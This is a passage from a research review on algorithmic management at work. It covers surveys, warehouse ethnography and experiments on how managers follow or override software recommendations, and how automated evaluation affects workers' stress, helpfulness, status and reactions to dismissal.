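Polls by companies with something to sell are a poor substitute for rigorous research. Suppose a website that sells help with CVs polls 1,300 managers and reports that most of them rely on AI for decisions about their staff. If the sample were random, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. But if the website polled only people who had signed up to answer online surveys, a larger sample would not correct the resulting bias. "Relying on AI" could also describe both a manager who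 has a chatbot tidy the wording of a review and one who lets it choose whom to dismiss.

### What workers report about their jobs

De Micheli and colleagues then compared workers who reported algorithmic management with similar workers who did not. They matched them by country, sector and occupation, and adjusted for factors including age, education, firm size and type of contract. Workers under algorithmic management were 6.2 percentage points more likely to report stress and 4.8 points more likely to say that work was bad for their health. Among all workers, 23.9 per cent reported stress. Workers under algorithmic management also scored 2 points lower on autonomy, but this difference could be due to chance.

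The result on autonomy is surprising, because much of the literature says that these systems take workers' freedom away. The measure may be too broad to show an effect on people like Dana if many of the 42 per cent meet the software only now and then. AIM-WORK supports this reading. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found more stress and less autonomy among the 2 per cent of workers who were subject to every form of digital monitoring and algorithmic management at once. They found the same among a further 7 per cent, many of them in transport, logistics and mining, whose employers tracked their location and directed their work by software. Another 9 per cent, most often in finance and insurance, had their activity monitored and were evaluated by software, but their working conditions were not noticeably worse.

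De Micheli and colleagues found the largest gap in whether workers could get an hour off when they needed it. Workers under algorithmic management were 6.3 points less likely to say they could. This is probably the closest any of the surveys comes to measuring a supervisor's discretion, since supervisors can often grant an hour off on the spot. The gap disappeared where workers had a formal procedure for contesting the program's decisions, but the procedure made no clear difference to stress or anything else the researchers examined.

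Employers who set up such a procedure may be more accommodating anyway, so the procedure itself may not deserve the credit. Such procedures are also far from universal. Of the 26 per cent of workers who told Eurofound's interviewers that a program decided part of their work, just over half knew of a clear way to raise a disagreement.

Eurofound's later analysis found that, of the uses of automated management, performance monitoring was most consistently linked with poor health and well-being. Among people whose jobs demanded too much of them, those who were monitored also reported more exhaustion, more work-family conflict and less engagement than the strain alone would predict. Automated task allocation neither eased nor worsened the effects of strain.

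Employees whose tasks were assigned by a program were more likely to say that technology had increased their interaction with colleagues, which contradicts the simplest worry, that automated management reduces contact between workers. Of the three practices, task allocation was the best predictor of this answer. Among all workers, 48 per cent said that technology had increased interaction. However, "interaction" includes a message passing a job to the next shift as well as a conversation about a sore shoulder. Experiments are needed to test whether people become less willing to help one another.

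Eurofound's figures show that the share of workers who say they can usually apply their own ideas at work has been falling since 2005, ten years before anyone used the term "algorithmic management". Causes other than tighter control by software must therefore account for at least part of the decline.

*Computer in command* (2024) gives a darker picture. For this report, the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, and its Nordic partners surveyed more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76 per cent experienced at least one form of algorithmic management. They reported less autonomy, heavier workloads, more stress and more worry about losing their jobs. The sample does not represent the whole workforce, because it consists of union members in sectors where employers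 use these systems heavily. It may well describe workplaces like Dana's better than an EU-wide average does.

### How warehouse workers deal with the numbers

Surveys record that a program monitors a worker, but not how she and her supervisor respond. To learn this, Cheon and Erickson (2025) spent two years on ethnographic research for *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, observing the online communities of Amazon warehouse workers and interviewing 16 workers.

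Cheon and Erickson describe a tracking system that links productivity measures, handheld devices, and the barcodes on products and workers' badges. Its records regularly differ from the work people have actually done, and somebody has to sort out the difference. Supervisors therefore still matter in a warehouse that measures nearly everything. But part of their job becomes explaining gaps in a record, which Colin did badly when he asked Dana about her 47 minutes six days late. Supervisors use whatever discretion they have to deal with the recorded number. Cheon and Erickson argue that the system and its discrepancies together lead people to treat workers and their labour as figures.

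Workers respond with what they call "tricks". To explain these, Cheon and Erickson turn to the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory while he studied it. The machine operators there made a game of beating their quotas, which they called "making out". Winning relieved the boredom and gave them a sense of control, and it also raised output, as management wanted. Force and extra pay could not fully explain how much effort they put into the game.

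Cheon and Erickson also see resistance combined with consent in the warehouse. They distinguish active consent-resistance, passive consent-resistance and non-consenting resistance. In the first two, workers get round the system in some way while still working on its terms. For example, a picker may feel that she has got round the required rate and still be working at it.

De Micheli and colleagues cite Cameron (2024), who found that many people in jobs run by algorithms like their work and feel that they have choices. The choices are frequent but narrow, and making them well gives workers a sense of mastery. A worker like that might tell an interviewer that she has plenty of autonomy, which could be another reason the difference measured in the surveys was so small.

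If the tricks work, the rate on Colin's screen partly reflects who knows them. Dana could have come closer to 90 in October by leaving the new colleague to deal with the pallet, and a picker who knew the right trick might have reached 90 without working harder than Dana. A manager can't tell these cases apart from the rate alone, but might be able to by watching the floor.

Cheon and Erickson present the tricks as things that individuals do, although the shared word suggests that workers discuss them. They also cite a study by Kusk and Bossen, who found that food couriers relied on local social networks to learn how to choose jobs, hours and vehicles. Software can evidently give workers a reason to talk to one another, but much of that talk is about coping with the software and may not do much for someone who needs help with a pallet.

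Sixteen interviews cannot show how common any of this is, even at Amazon. Cheon and Erickson expect Amazon's methods to shape nearly all data-driven warehouses soon, because competitors copy them. But they also cite research finding that this kind of control was particularly effective on people with little experience of stable employment and no other job to go to. The same scanner may put less pressure on a picker who could easily find work elsewhere.

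### Other workplaces, including some where the tools helped

Case studies from other workplaces vary widely. De Micheli and colleagues describe a logistics company whose software gave an overview of goods coming in and going out, which helped workers plan and helped the company have enough staff at busy times. In a healthcare case, data analysis replaced some manual tasks and improved the flow of information. In some workplaces in both sectors, people still made most of the decisions, even where software supported them or automated parts of the work. People mostly used these systems to see what was coming, and the systems were not used to assess workers' performance.

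The results were worse at a Swedish transport company, where software planned pick-ups and drop-offs so tightly that it put drivers under stress and did not allow for their need to eat or use a toilet. A human dispatcher can also plan badly, but a driver can at least tell her that he hasn't had time to eat. In South Africa, workers reported that they had to leave the premises to use a toilet and that biometric records were used to time these breaks. They compared their workplace to a prison.

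De Micheli and colleagues report milder effects in Italy and France, which they attribute to stronger regulation and unions. Managers in some workplaces used the data to find faults in the process, while those in others used it to make people work faster. Managers looking for faults in the process would treat Dana's 12 minutes as a reason to buy better scanners.

There is less direct evidence about what happens to supervisors. De Micheli and colleagues interviewed five people from unions, business, academia and other bodies. Two of them, an executive at the technology company Wipro and a teacher of workplace design at New York University, said these systems made decisions more top-down and reduced the role of middle managers. They also thought informal contact at work was declining. These are the opinions of two informed outsiders, and they seem to conflict with what managers in the OECD's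 study said, which was that they had gained autonomy. Both accounts could be right if a manager gains freedom over small matters, such as who works on Saturday, while head office sets the targets and decides what counts as idle time.

### Why cause remains uncertain

Dana's employer may have bought its tracking software because picking was already hurried work. If so, pickers under the software would report more stress than other workers even if the software had no effect. De Micheli and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing people in the same occupation and sector, but two call centres in the same city can still have very different targets and bosses. Their data all come from one point in time, and they warn that such data can hardly establish causes. A survey that followed the same workers before and after their employer installed a system would be more convincing. The Joint Research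 Centre (2026) attributes the shortage of evidence on job quality largely to the lack of large, comparable surveys that distinguish one practice from another.

Fieldwork comes closer than surveys to showing how one event leads to another, because a researcher can follow a gap in the scans to a supervisor's question and then to a warning. But it usually lacks a comparison with workplaces that don't use automated management. Burawoy's machine operators made a game of meeting their quotas without any algorithm, so quotas alone may be enough to produce tricks, and a foreman with a stopwatch might have had much the same effect as the scanner.

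How researchers gain access also skews what they find. De Micheli and colleagues note that companies, particularly in logistics, are reluctant to share their experience with these systems. Those that do let researchers in may have less to hide. Researchers who bypass the employer by reading workers' online forums may hear more from people with a grievance. Neither group can find out what a manager would have decided about the same worker if the screen had shown a different number, because that requires an experiment that changes the number.

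## Experiments on people who review a machine's recommendations

An experimenter can randomly assign reviewers to two groups, give both groups the same CVs but different recommendations, and compare their choices. A large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the recommendations. Two large experiments on hiring used this method, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one, reviewers largely followed the software's recommendations, and in the other they nearly ignored them.

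### Copying a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied 528 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each scenario, participants read a job description and five men's CVs, and had four minutes to pick three candidates to interview. Two of the men had names and club memberships that suggested they were white, and another two appeared to be Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Other people had already rated these four men's work histories as about equally good. The fifth man had experience in the wrong occupation, so anyone who picked him was probably not paying attention.

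The first scenario came without recommendations. The next three included recommendations of some candidates, which appeared to come from software but which the researchers had simulated. One set of recommendations was neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three language models had ranked similar CVs. For the severe bias, they recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The bias either matched American stereotypes about race and status or contradicted them, which made six conditions.

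The table shows how often, by the researchers' estimate, participants chose more white than non-white candidates.

| Recommendation | High-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner | Low-status jobs, such as housekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favoured white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
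| Severely favoured non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants favoured the software's preferred group up to 90 per cent of the time, the paper's main figure, when the software was severely biased and the jobs were high-status. They resisted the severe bias a little, since full compliance would have meant 100 per cent. With moderate bias, their choices did not differ significantly from the software's.

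The 90 per cent figure also makes the effect on who gets an interview seem larger than it is. Participants had to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate picked two from one group and one from the other. If 90 per cent of choices have a white majority, white candidates get about 63 per cent of the interviews, compared with 50 per cent without recommendations and a possible maximum of 67 per cent. An employer with thousands of applicants would still turn away many people because of their race.

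The four candidates were about equally good, so the recommendation worked as a tie-breaker, and following it did not mean choosing a worse candidate. The discrimination is visible only across many choices, and each participant saw just one severely biased list. A recruiter with a single shortlist has the same difficulty, but her employer could find the pattern because it holds all the shortlists.

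Doubts about the software did not consistently protect people from its bias. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6 per cent less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the software severely favoured non-white candidates. Those who called the recommendations unimportant barely changed their choices when severe bias matched the usual stereotypes, but changed them by 49.3 per cent on average when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues think that people may resist a bias more easily when it is familiar. This part of their analysis was exploratory, so later research would need to confirm the results.

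The researchers dropped 345 of the original 2,300 scenarios because participants picked the unqualified fifth candidate, and another 429 because of an error in how often the software recommended each candidate. This left 1,526 scenarios. Researchers normally exclude careless answers, but an employer cannot do the same with its careless reviewers.

### Professionals who went their own way

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. The job and loan applicants were more than 500 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay in a game. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and, from each pair, chose whom to hire for the adding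 task or lend money to.

The human resources professionals earned points for every sum that one of their chosen applicants solved correctly, and the average payment was about €6. They knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and score from an interview questionnaire.

Roughly a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. Participants with a system saw which characteristics it preferred and a grade for each characteristic of each applicant. The researchers also told them whether relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

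Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Tossing a coin would have given 50. This cost them money, because the systems were better judges than they were:

| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums by the people hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums if the professional had always followed the system | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |
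| Points repaid by the borrowers chosen | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Points repaid if the professional had always followed the system | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |

Without AI, the professionals were no better than chance at picking applicants. The gains they missed may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers trained the systems on the same pool of applicants that the professionals judged and kept no separate group for a final test.

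Measured by points earned, the professionals relied too little on both systems. But the generic system earned more partly because it used gender and nationality, and an employer that followed it for that reason could be breaking the law. A reviewer may therefore be right to reject such a recommendation, even if doing so loses points. Whether an override counts as an error depends on the goal, as it did when Dana spent 26 minutes on her colleague's pallet.

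Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54 per cent of the time. They were also 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country than one from their own. The fair system removed the preference for women, and the generic one pushed choices towards men and Germans. The team's two accounts differ on the size of the shift towards men. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes a reversal from favouring women to favouring men. The longer report's detailed results show that the preference for women shrank overall and reversed among male professionals.

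The professionals knew whether they were using the fair system or the generic one, but they were no more likely to follow the fair one and did not rate it as fairer. Those who said they relied on the system did not follow it more often than those who said they didn't rely on it. An employer therefore learns little by asking managers whether they think critically about the software's recommendations.

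The team had asked the professionals beforehand what kind of applicant they liked. Those who preferred women chose women more often, and those who preferred Italians chose Italians more often. These preferences had about the same influence with either system as with none. In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues describe these choices as people overriding the fair system to suit their own discriminatory preferences, which wrongly suggests that the software provoked the discrimination. The researchers also tested whether people used an unbiased score as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely, and found no sign of it.

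### Why one group followed and the other did not

The experiments differed in almost everything that could affect how people treat advice.

| | Wilson and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Members of an online panel | Human resources and banking professionals |
| Pay | $8.65, whatever they chose | Depended on how a chosen applicant performed |
| Task | Pick three of five CVs in four minutes | Pick one of two applicants, each described by six facts |
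| Candidates | Four equally good, one unqualified | Varied in how well they performed |
| Explanation | Recommendations only, with the purpose of the study hidden | A grade for each fact, and a statement about discrimination |

Neither team varied these features within its own experiment, so it is uncertain which of them mattered. Pay is a poor explanation, because the professionals earned more if they followed the system and still did not follow it, although nobody told them how their choices had turned out, so they could not learn that following it earned them more. The warning about discrimination cannot explain much either, because the professionals ignored the fair system just as often. Hiring experience made no clear difference among the online participants, which is slight evidence against the idea that professionals are simply harder to sway.

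A likelier explanation is that the professionals could check the software's grade against their own criteria. Before they saw any applicants, they had stated which characteristics mattered to them, and the researchers had shown them a table of their answers. The two applicants then differed on those characteristics. The online participants had four similar CVs, limited time and no stated criteria, so the recommendation may have been the easiest reason to choose one man over another.

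Colin's situation is more like the second of these. He opens ten proposals at the end of a shift, and nobody has asked him to write down what would justify a dismissal before he sees what the software proposes. But he is deciding whether to dismiss a picker he knows, rather than choosing among four equally good strangers, so the 90 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how often he would approve a dismissal.

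The results also conflict less than they seem to. In both experiments, a biased recommendation moved choices in the direction of its bias, strongly in one and weakly in the other, and people did not reliably filter the bias out in either. The Commission's summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This holds whether reviewers follow the software too much or follow their own preferences instead.

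### Explanations, feedback and bias tests

Employers often hope that reviewers will catch more errors if they understand how the software works. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) tested this in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* with 1,263 people who made estimates with the help of an algorithm. The participants could not judge the quality of the algorithm's advice, so the researchers concluded that it was a credence good, which is something whose quality buyers cannot judge even after they have used it, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary.

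They then gave some participants an explanation of how the algorithm worked. More of these people recognised that it was biased, but their estimates got worse. In *Human Oversight Done Right*, a policy brief on the experiment, Walter (2023) says more mildly that average decision quality did not improve. He argues that spotting poor advice and correcting it are separate skills. Colin could learn that the software counts equipment faults as idle time, but he would still need the fault log to know that Dana's scanner was dead for 12 minutes.

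In an article for The Parliament Magazine, Walter wrote that people "do not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations", even when they have an explanation and work with the algorithm over several rounds.

Feedback worked better. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after every round, participants made better estimates and became better at recognising bias. Walter expects this to help mainly in stable conditions, where the algorithm, task, data and reviewer all stay the same. Warehouse managers do many similar reviews, but unlike an estimation task, Dana's case only partly has a correct answer that someone could show them. Feedback could at least cover the facts. For example, someone could tell Colin a week later that the scanner had been broken.

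Bias training has weaker support. In the American hiring experiment, half of the participants took an implicit association test before they chose candidates, and half took it afterwards. The test is a timed sorting task of about five minutes that measures how quickly people link a group, here a racial one, with an idea such as high status. Many employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. According to Wilson and colleagues, taking the test first could increase the selection of candidates who did not fit a job's stereotype by 13 per cent.

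The statistical evidence for the 13 per cent figure is weak. The figure refers to a rise of about 13 per cent in preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, and a similar fall in preference for Asian candidates for low-status ones. The order of the tasks significantly changed how participants treated high-status and low-status jobs overall, but none of the direct comparisons between particular groups was statistically significant, and the researchers describe the 13 per cent as a trend. They report no significant evidence that the test made people follow the software less.

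A participant's score on the test also did not predict whom he chose. If the test works, it may therefore work as a reminder, and the researchers suggest that other reminders could work equally well. Participants took the test and chose candidates in the same session, so the experiment cannot show whether any effect would last until the following week. A reminder about racial stereotypes would also not help Colin with a faulty scanner.

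### What the reviewer's boss wants

A reviewer at work usually has a superior who judges her decisions. Mirko Kremer (Frankfurt School of Finance and Management), Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam (both ESMT Berlin) recreated this relationship in a laboratory experiment. One person received a model's recommendation and either followed it or decided differently. A second person, acting as manager, then set the first person's bonus. Some managers could see all the recommendations, while others could see only one or none.

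Managers paid less to people who had departed from the recommendation, even when doing so was justified and led to a better outcome, according to a press release on ResponseSource. *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, a blog post that quotes the researchers, adds that a penalty was especially likely if the decision turned out badly. The press release does not give the size of the penalty, so a reader cannot tell whether it was large enough to change what a sensible employee would do. The researchers believe it was, and that fear of punishment leads employees to ignore their own expertise.

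The experiment supports the argument that following the system is often the safest course for someone in Colin's position. It also implies that better training could solve only part of the problem. Training might teach him to recognise a bad proposal, but he would still have to explain rejecting it to a superior who trusts the software more than she trusts him.

Being watched can also make people rely less on a machine's recommendations. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers hoped for a contract extension, which depended on feedback from a human resources evaluator. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed it less often, and their work got worse as a result.

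The two findings are compatible. Kremer and his colleagues observed how managers reward people, while Almog observed what workers do when they worry about how others see them. A worker who sorts images may fear that relying on the AI makes her seem replaceable, and a manager may fear that rejecting a formal recommendation makes him seem reckless. In both cases, people adjust how much they rely on the advice for reasons unrelated to whether it is right.

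Managers also have reasons to please the people below them. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys, in which 242 experienced managers evaluated an imaginary employee. The managers could use an algorithm's score for the employee's customer relations or rely on their own judgement. About 60 per cent used the score when it was high, but only about 42 per cent did when it was low. Reluctance to use the low score was associated with concern about damaging the relationship with the employee, not with a belief that the algorithm was faulty.

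Managers who could change the final score were no more willing to use a low rating. Others could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback, and 63 per cent of them used the low rating. Managers who had altered the weights felt they understood how the algorithm reached the score, and the researchers attribute the difference to this. Neither the time they spent on it nor a general sense of control explained the result.

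Unlike in Biermann's experiment, insight into the algorithm seems to have helped here. But Biermann and his co-authors checked whether people's answers were correct, whereas Lin and his colleagues measured whether managers used the algorithm. Their employee was imaginary, so there was no true level of performance to compare the rating with. A manager who sets the weights may also choose ones that produce a kinder score. The 63 per cent therefore shows that managers accepted the tool more readily, not that they rated anyone more accurately.

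Humphreys has a good argument for regarding the managers' leniency as a bias. An employee who never hears about a weakness cannot work on it, and may be shocked when a stricter manager takes over. But leniency would have protected Dana, whose low rate was a poor measure of her work. Managers who examine bad news more closely than good news will catch more of the errors that hurt workers than of those that help them. Where someone can lose her job over a low score, an employer might reasonably prefer that imbalance.

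Colin is under both pressures at once. He has to work beside Dana if he spares her, and to face his own boss if he spares too many people. The experiments tested each pressure separately, so they do not show which would affect his decision more.

### Older experiments and better software

Dell'Acqua's earlier study, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, suggested that better software can make people worse reviewers. He gave recruiters AI of different quality. Those with the lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, mainly because of gains among the most experienced recruiters. He concluded that a company might get the best combined results from people and AI by choosing the weaker AI, depending on the people's effort and skill.

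In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved a decision. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI, and to make them worse than the AI's own when it was better. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment fit this pattern well.

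Those results concern systems that are now several generations old, and the two large hiring experiments do not bring the evidence up to date. Gaudeul and colleagues used random forests, a long-established technique that combines the votes of many decision trees. Wilson's team simulated its recommendations and based the moderate bias on language models already in use by 2024. Almog's experiment is more recent, but it involved sorting images, which is very different from deciding whether to dismiss someone.

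A current language model could make a reviewer either less or more likely to reject a wrong recommendation. It makes fewer mistakes, so the reviewer might stop looking for them, as Dell'Acqua's argument implies. It can also justify a wrong recommendation in fluent prose, which may be harder to reject than a bare grade. But the reviewer could ask it whether the idle time might have come from a broken scanner, and a good model might suggest checking the fault log. An experiment that compared a grade, a written justification and a conversation, with known errors in all three, would help to show which effect is stronger.

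### Reviewers who know the worker

The biggest difference between these experiments and Dana's warehouse is that Colin can know things the software doesn't. The Joint Research Centre's team deliberately gave its systems the same facts about applicants that the professionals saw. This made the comparison fair, but it removed the main reason to have a human reviewer, because a professional who overrode the system could not be acting on facts it lacked. In the warehouse, Colin can ask the technician about the scanner, and he may have seen Dana holding her shoulder.

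In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they thought they were better than AI at judging a person's particular situation, and doubted that it could assess "soft" qualities. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and information about whether their decisions had turned out well. The experiment doesn't support their confidence, since their own choices were no better than chance. But it tested how well they judged strangers who were adding up numbers, and a human resources manager could be bad at that but good at noticing when a colleague is ill.

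The same professionals saw it as their job to represent their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. People who know that a warning is unfair may therefore still not say so.

Some evidence comes from people who decide real cases and have more information than a score. Walter cites research by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues on a child welfare agency in the United States, where staff overruled many wrong recommendations. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 40 per cent in borderline cases. One possible reason is that a judge who follows a recommendation can point to it if the defendant commits another crime.

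*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates in predicting who would reoffend were no different from those of judges without the tool. A reviewer can therefore both accept and reject a system's recommendations often without deciding any better than she would have alone. Judges have a case file and a hearing, so they know more than the online participants did, but they do not usually have to work with the defendant afterwards.

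Familiarity with the worker could make a review better or worse. A manager who has known a picker for three years may know that she never complains about pain, but he may also hold a grudge against her. A short experiment with invented candidates leaves out both influences, as well as the effects of time. Wilson's participants reviewed four lists and the European professionals reviewed 12 pairs, whereas a shift manager may approve proposals for years. His habits will depend on how often anyone has questioned them. Company records of overrides cover such long periods, but they lack the laboratory's control over who sees which recommendation.

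## Studies of how automation affects motivation and ties between workers

Pickers who saw that the tipped pallet counted against Dana have a practical reason to walk past the next one. Psychologists and economists have tested whether automated management makes people less willing to help even when helping can't hurt their ratings. They have also studied how people react when software sets their pay or dismisses them. Many of these studies are experiments, but most of the tasks lasted only minutes.

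### Less help for colleagues

The most direct evidence on helping comes from Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation*. They ran five studies with 3,153 participants and registered their plans beforehand so that they could not choose hypotheses after seeing the data. Overall, people were less motivated to help others when algorithms carried out management tasks than when people did.

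In a survey of workers in transport, distribution and logistics, those managed by algorithms were less inclined to help or support colleagues, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as organisation size, satisfaction with management, and income. But firms that buy tracking software may already have been less friendly before they bought it.

A field experiment with a German van-rental company avoided this problem. The researchers paid about 1,000 gig workers to write slogans for the company's social media campaigns. They randomly divided the workers into two groups, one guided and evaluated by an algorithm and the other by a person. Afterwards, they asked the workers for advice that would help others write good slogans. *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), the team's own summary, reports that workers under the algorithm offered roughly 20 per cent less advice,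 and that their advice was worse.

The slogans were about equally good in both groups, so an employer that measured only output would have noticed nothing wrong. Fear of falling behind cannot easily explain the result, because the workers had already finished the job.

However, these workers were advising strangers they would never meet. Dana will see her new colleague again tomorrow and may need his help one day, which could make her more willing to help than the slogan writers were. The logistics survey offers some support for this, since regular social contact among workers seemed to protect them from the effect.

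Granulo and colleagues attribute the drop in helping to objectification, seeing a person as a tool valued only for what it produces. If software evaluates pickers only by their rate of work, they may start to see one another the same way and feel less concern for a colleague in trouble. People objectify their colleagues to some extent even without software. Belmi and Schroeder (2020), in *Human "Resources"?*, point out that people are less interested in making close friends at work than elsewhere, and use more transactional language there, such as "networking" instead of "socializing". Automated evaluation may strengthen this tendency to objectify colleagues, which workplaces already encourage.

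The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because researchers can randomly assign a worker's manager but not her attitude toward her colleagues. Something else that accompanies objectification, such as a lower mood, might be the real cause.

### Evaluation and scheduling

In another of the five studies, participants read about a manager who evaluated workers' performance or planned their schedules, either alone or with an algorithm. The algorithm reduced the desire to help only when it was used for evaluation. A program that plans supermarket shifts may therefore do little damage to relations between staff, while Dana's pick rate may do a lot. Eurofound's survey is consistent with this, since employees who were assigned tasks by a program were more likely to say that technology had increased their contact with colleagues.

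The result suggests that employers cannot solve the problem by adding a human reviewer. In this study, the desire to help fell when the manager used the algorithm to evaluate people, even though the algorithm never acted alone. A further study that directly tested human involvement had the same outcome. If this holds in warehouses, having Colin approve the warnings will not make pickers more willing to help one another.

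Still, Granulo and colleagues did not systematically vary how much the human contributed to the evaluation. A manager who spends an hour checking each score and talking to the picker might have a different effect from one who only clicks "approve". The researchers also suggest testing whether it matters if the algorithm rewards people or, like Dana's software, only punishes them.

### Lower status

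Automated management also seems to lower people's sense of their standing at work. In *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) define status as how much other people respect or admire someone. They ran five preregistered studies in which American adults rated status on seven-point scales.

| What participants did | Number | Human manager | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
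| Full-time employees compared their present boss with an algorithm | 229 | 5.14 | 4.67 |
| People without full-time jobs considered remote data work | 203 | 4.69 | 4.21 |
| Participants imagined that a new person or an algorithm replaced their boss | 203 | 4.21 | 3.92 |
| Participants imagined that they or a colleague had taken a remote data job | 802 | 4.09 | 3.69 |
| Participants named a coffee shop and received feedback | 202 | 3.63 | 3.17 |

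The first comparison was between a real boss and an imagined replacement, so some of the drop may reflect a dislike of change. In the third study, all participants imagined a new boss, and the gap was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Participants also thought that work was less complex when an algorithm managed it. Jago and colleagues believe this explains the loss of status. In their view, people assume that algorithms can manage only simple work, and conclude that anyone managed by one must have a simple job. The statistics fit this account, but the researchers acknowledge that they could also have modelled the reverse, with low status making a job seem simple.

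Lower status did not necessarily deter people. When the researchers offered participants in the second study real job advertisements, 51 per cent asked to see jobs with an algorithm as manager. The study ran during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people wanted remote work, and some participants may just have been curious.

The coffee-shop study has the strongest design because every participant had the same manager, a program built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The program commented on each participant's first idea for a name, asked for a better one and scored the second out of 50. The researchers promised a dollar to the top fifth. They told some participants that the manager was a person and others that it was an algorithm, and added a 20-second wait to make the human version believable.

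Participants who thought their manager was an algorithm reported lower status, both before and after the task, than those who thought they had a human manager. They also felt the company had treated them with less politeness, dignity and respect. The gap in status was modest. A randomly chosen participant who thought they had a human manager would report higher status than a randomly chosen participant from the other group about 59% of the time.

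Only the label differed between the groups, so the label must have caused the gap. People can therefore feel less respected under software that treats them exactly as a person would, but the study cannot show whether real software treats them worse. The researchers ran the study before the release of ChatGPT, and the belief that algorithms can manage only simple work may have weakened since.

### Imagined managers and real ones

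Four of Jago's five studies asked people about hypothetical managers, and Granulo's comparison of evaluation with scheduling also relied on an imagined workplace. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, argue that such studies exaggerate the harm. People underestimate how well they will adapt to a change, and those who have never had an AI manager may base their answers on news stories, which are mostly negative. Case studies of workers who already have an AI manager can understate the harm, because people who fear for their jobs may claim to be happier than they are.

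To avoid both problems, they hired 504 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to take a 100-question personality test. Participants knew that either a researcher or an algorithm would judge whether they had taken the test seriously, and that a $1.30 bonus depended on the verdict. The researcher and the algorithm applied the same criteria. A day later, 363 participants came back for their results, and the team deliberately gave half of them the wrong result.

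About 64 per cent of workers took the test seriously, whether their manager was a human or an algorithm. The groups did not differ significantly in motivation, in how fair they thought the process was, or in whether they would do a similar job again. Workers who took it seriously but wrongly lost the bonus felt unfairly treated, but no more or less so when an algorithm was responsible than when a human was. In a separate survey of 488 people in the UK by the same team, 66 per cent had disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

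This null result weakens the general claim that people lose motivation when software manages them. It does not contradict Granulo's findings, because the participants worked alone and nobody measured whether they would help a colleague. A personality test with $1.30 at stake is also a poor guide to how warehouse pickers feel after years of being monitored by scanner.

### Dismissal by an algorithm

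*An Experimental Test of Algorithmic Dismissals* (Corgnet, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which either a human boss or an algorithm decided which of two workers to dismiss. The algorithm always dismissed the less productive worker, while human bosses could choose freely. Across a broad range of tasks, dismissed workers reacted more negatively to the human decisions than to the algorithm's, and spitefulness made the reaction to human decisions worse. Corgnet concludes that algorithms could help to "tame negative reactions to dismissals".

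The human boss and the algorithm also differed in how they chose whom to dismiss. The algorithm dismissed the less productive worker, so a worker it dismissed knew she had produced less than the other. The human boss was free to choose, so a dismissed worker could suspect, perhaps rightly, that the boss had been careless or had preferred her rival. A further group, in which a human boss had to dismiss the less productive worker, would show whether people resent human decisions as such or resent the boss's discretion.

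The algorithm also had an accurate measure of what each worker had produced, whereas Dana's software counts time with a dead scanner as idle time. Workers who calmly accept a decision based on accurate figures may not accept one they know is based on errors. Losing a task in a laboratory is also much less serious than losing the wage that pays the rent.

### A pay cut without protest

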